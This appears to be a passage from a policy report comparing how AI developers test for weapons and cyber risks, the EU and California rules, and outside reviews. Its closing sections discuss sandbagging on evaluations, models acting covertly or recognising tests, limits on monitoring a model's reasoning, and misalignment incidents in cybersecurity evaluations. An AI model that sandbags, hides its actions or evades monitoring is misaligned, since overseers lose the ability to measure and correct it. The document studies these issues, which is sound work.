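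OpenAI describes only two targets in the expert tests, so the tests don't literally show success against "many" critical systems. Treating the threshold as met was still reasonable. Two successes against different kinds of well-protected software are strong evidence of a general skill, and Irregular separately found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases. Wrongly treating the threshold as unmet could also have done far more harm than wrongly treating it as met.

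OpenAI's threat model includes small groups and well-resourced ones, and three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on a common system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. But in the expert tests, the model was the only attacker. This suits a threshold about acting without human help, but it doesn't show how much a group of beginners could achieve with the model while its safeguards are on.

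OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest network range in all 12 attempts, so rating it lower than its predecessor would be hard to justify.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may be getting close to these levels. Reaching an alert threshold leads to more testing and preparation, but Google doesn't treat it as a finding that the model is dangerous.

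For biological and similar weapons, the September 2025 version of the framework concerned attackers with low to medium resources. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice questions and open-ended probing by experts, and published its report that November. It concluded that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but rarely anything new or complete enough to help such attackers significantly.

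In cybersecurity, Google's models had reached the alert threshold earlier in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro then failed every challenge that required a complete attack, and Google judged that it remained below the critical level. Google's decision therefore rested on these challenges, much as OpenAI's rested on its expert tests, but OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and other companies' models now complete whole simulated attacks, so Google's later models are less likely to stay below the critical level by failing such challenges.

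Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro and obtained assessments from private firms, including Apollo Research. The public mostly saw Google's summary of the findings, so readers couldn't compare the outside testers' methods with Google's own.

### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 works backwards, like a fault tree, from catastrophic outcomes such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company or the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta then asks whether its model would be uniquely necessary to bring about such an outcome. This is a clear way to choose risks and attackers, but Meta published little evidence. Its model card for Llama 4, released two months later, described expert-designed tests for weapons risks but gave no scores that readers could compare with a threshold.

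A test for unique necessity is also easy to pass. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is uniquely necessary, so each company could pass by citing the other's model, even though attackers would be better off than if neither had been released.

xAI went nearly the other way in 2025. Its card for Grok 4 gave scores on public biology and cyber benchmarks, but appeared more than a month after the model. The company's risk framework of that August set numerical limits mainly on how often the model could answer dangerous requests, for example fewer than 1 in 20 on one internal set. That measures safeguards. It doesn't establish what the model could do for someone who got past them, and the framework had no equivalent to Anthropic's tabletop exercises.

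The leading Chinese developers have published detailed accounts of training and performance, but much less about dangerous capabilities. Moonshot, for instance, tested whether Kimi K2 would comply with harmful requests, but its 2025 technical report didn't set a capability threshold for weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have done broader work. In July 2025 they published a risk framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, and the laboratory tested models from several companies against it.

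Testing after release is useful to governments and other developers, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release. This delay matters most for models that people can download.

### The labs compared

The rows for Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers describe their published practice in 2025. All of these developers have since released stronger models.

| Developer | How it chooses risks | Attacker | Evidence that carries the decision | What outsiders checked |
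|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Two fixed thresholds | People with basic training; a well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Expert red teaming and tabletop exercises | Outsiders ran and graded some tests, but published no overall verdict |
| OpenAI, biology | Two thresholds, then bottlenecks | Novices; experts | Bottleneck tests | SecureBio ran its own tests |
| OpenAI, cyber | A threshold and three catastrophic scenarios | Small and well-resourced groups; the model itself | Complete attacks on real software | Irregular and AISI ran their own attacks |
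| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels with earlier alerts | For weapons, attackers with low to medium resources | Expert probing for weapons; complete attacks for cyber | AISI and private firms had early access |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, traced backwards | Attackers at several skill levels | Unclear without published scores | Few published results |
| xAI | Misuse and loss of control | Described only in general terms | Benchmarks and answer rates | Few published results |
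| Leading Chinese developers | No common published method | Rarely specified | Performance and refusal tests | Shanghai AI Laboratory and others tested released models |

### What the law requires

Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The European rules give more detail on how to test, and California's on what to publish.

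Companies that follow the European code must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also use a structured process to look for others. This coverage is limited because the code sets a minimum list of harms but leaves companies to work out the failure modes within each one.

The code calls for elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, and for evaluations that reduce the risk of both underelicitation and sandbagging. Elicitation must also match what likely misusers could do, so a company may need both a broad search for the model's best performance and a test built around a particular attacker.

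The code also calls for qualified, independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The company sends its full report to the European Commission's AI Office and must publish a summary only if it would help others assess or reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026.

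The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

California's law, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

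The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. The casualty threshold is far below the tens of thousands of deaths in Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm. Companies may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed.

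Neither set of rules prescribes a test for biological weapons or a score that would prevent a release. A company could follow California's law by publishing an accurate account of a weak evaluation and stating that no outsider had checked it. Readers would at least know this, and the law makes it risky for a company to publish misleading statements about its tests.

### What outside reviewers concluded

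The outside critics who questioned the token budget for the RNA task also reviewed the rest of Anthropic's September 2026 weapons assessment of Mythos 5.1. They accepted the decision on CB-2 but were less satisfied with the evidence. The decision depended heavily on subjective assessments by what might have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemistry. The critics wanted larger panels and new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks, partly because human exercises are slow and may not keep up with new models.

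The critics' most serious complaint was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of the weapons risk. METR had tested the model's research abilities and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's, but no outsider had published a comparable assessment on biology. The critics proposed that Anthropic give an assessor all the private data behind its decision, answer follow-up questions, and let the assessor publish a conclusion.

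The card partly addresses these points. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of its evaluations itself, but says outside evaluators contribute to its risk decisions under its compliance framework. Dyno graded the RNA task, Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise, and outside specialists took part in the red teaming. Anthropic also agrees that automated tests aren't conclusive for its strongest models, and says it is working to fix the problems with the helpful-only version. These steps make the individual results more credible, but only Anthropic has publicly judged whether the evidence as a whole supports the decision.

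Reviewers without private access can assess little more than the published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examined how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not test the models.

METR's October 2026 review of another Anthropic document, the *Risk Report* (2026), shows how much access can matter. The report covers all of Anthropic's models and argues in eight main claims that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The seventh is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which is the same kind of completeness premise that a coverage evaluation needs.

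METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

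METR's agreement rests on a form of inability argument, which will weaken as models become more capable. The review concerned misalignment, so it doesn't fill the gap in outside assessment of weapons risk. Anthropic's report lists several of the relevant uncertainties, including that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

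Even testers who do get access may not have enough time or information. AISI examined how easily developers could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. In the account OpenAI published, AISI says limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. AISI also received incomplete summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80 percent missing on long simulated cyberattacks. It therefore made no claim about whether developers could monitor the model reliably overall.

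OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these limitations alongside the results. The testers who complained to Axios about short visits have the same problem. A few days may be enough to run an existing benchmark, but such short visits favour coverage of known tasks over emulation. Many outside testers don't have time to build a realistic target, let a model work on it for 41 hours as OpenAI's experts did, and then investigate how it succeeded.
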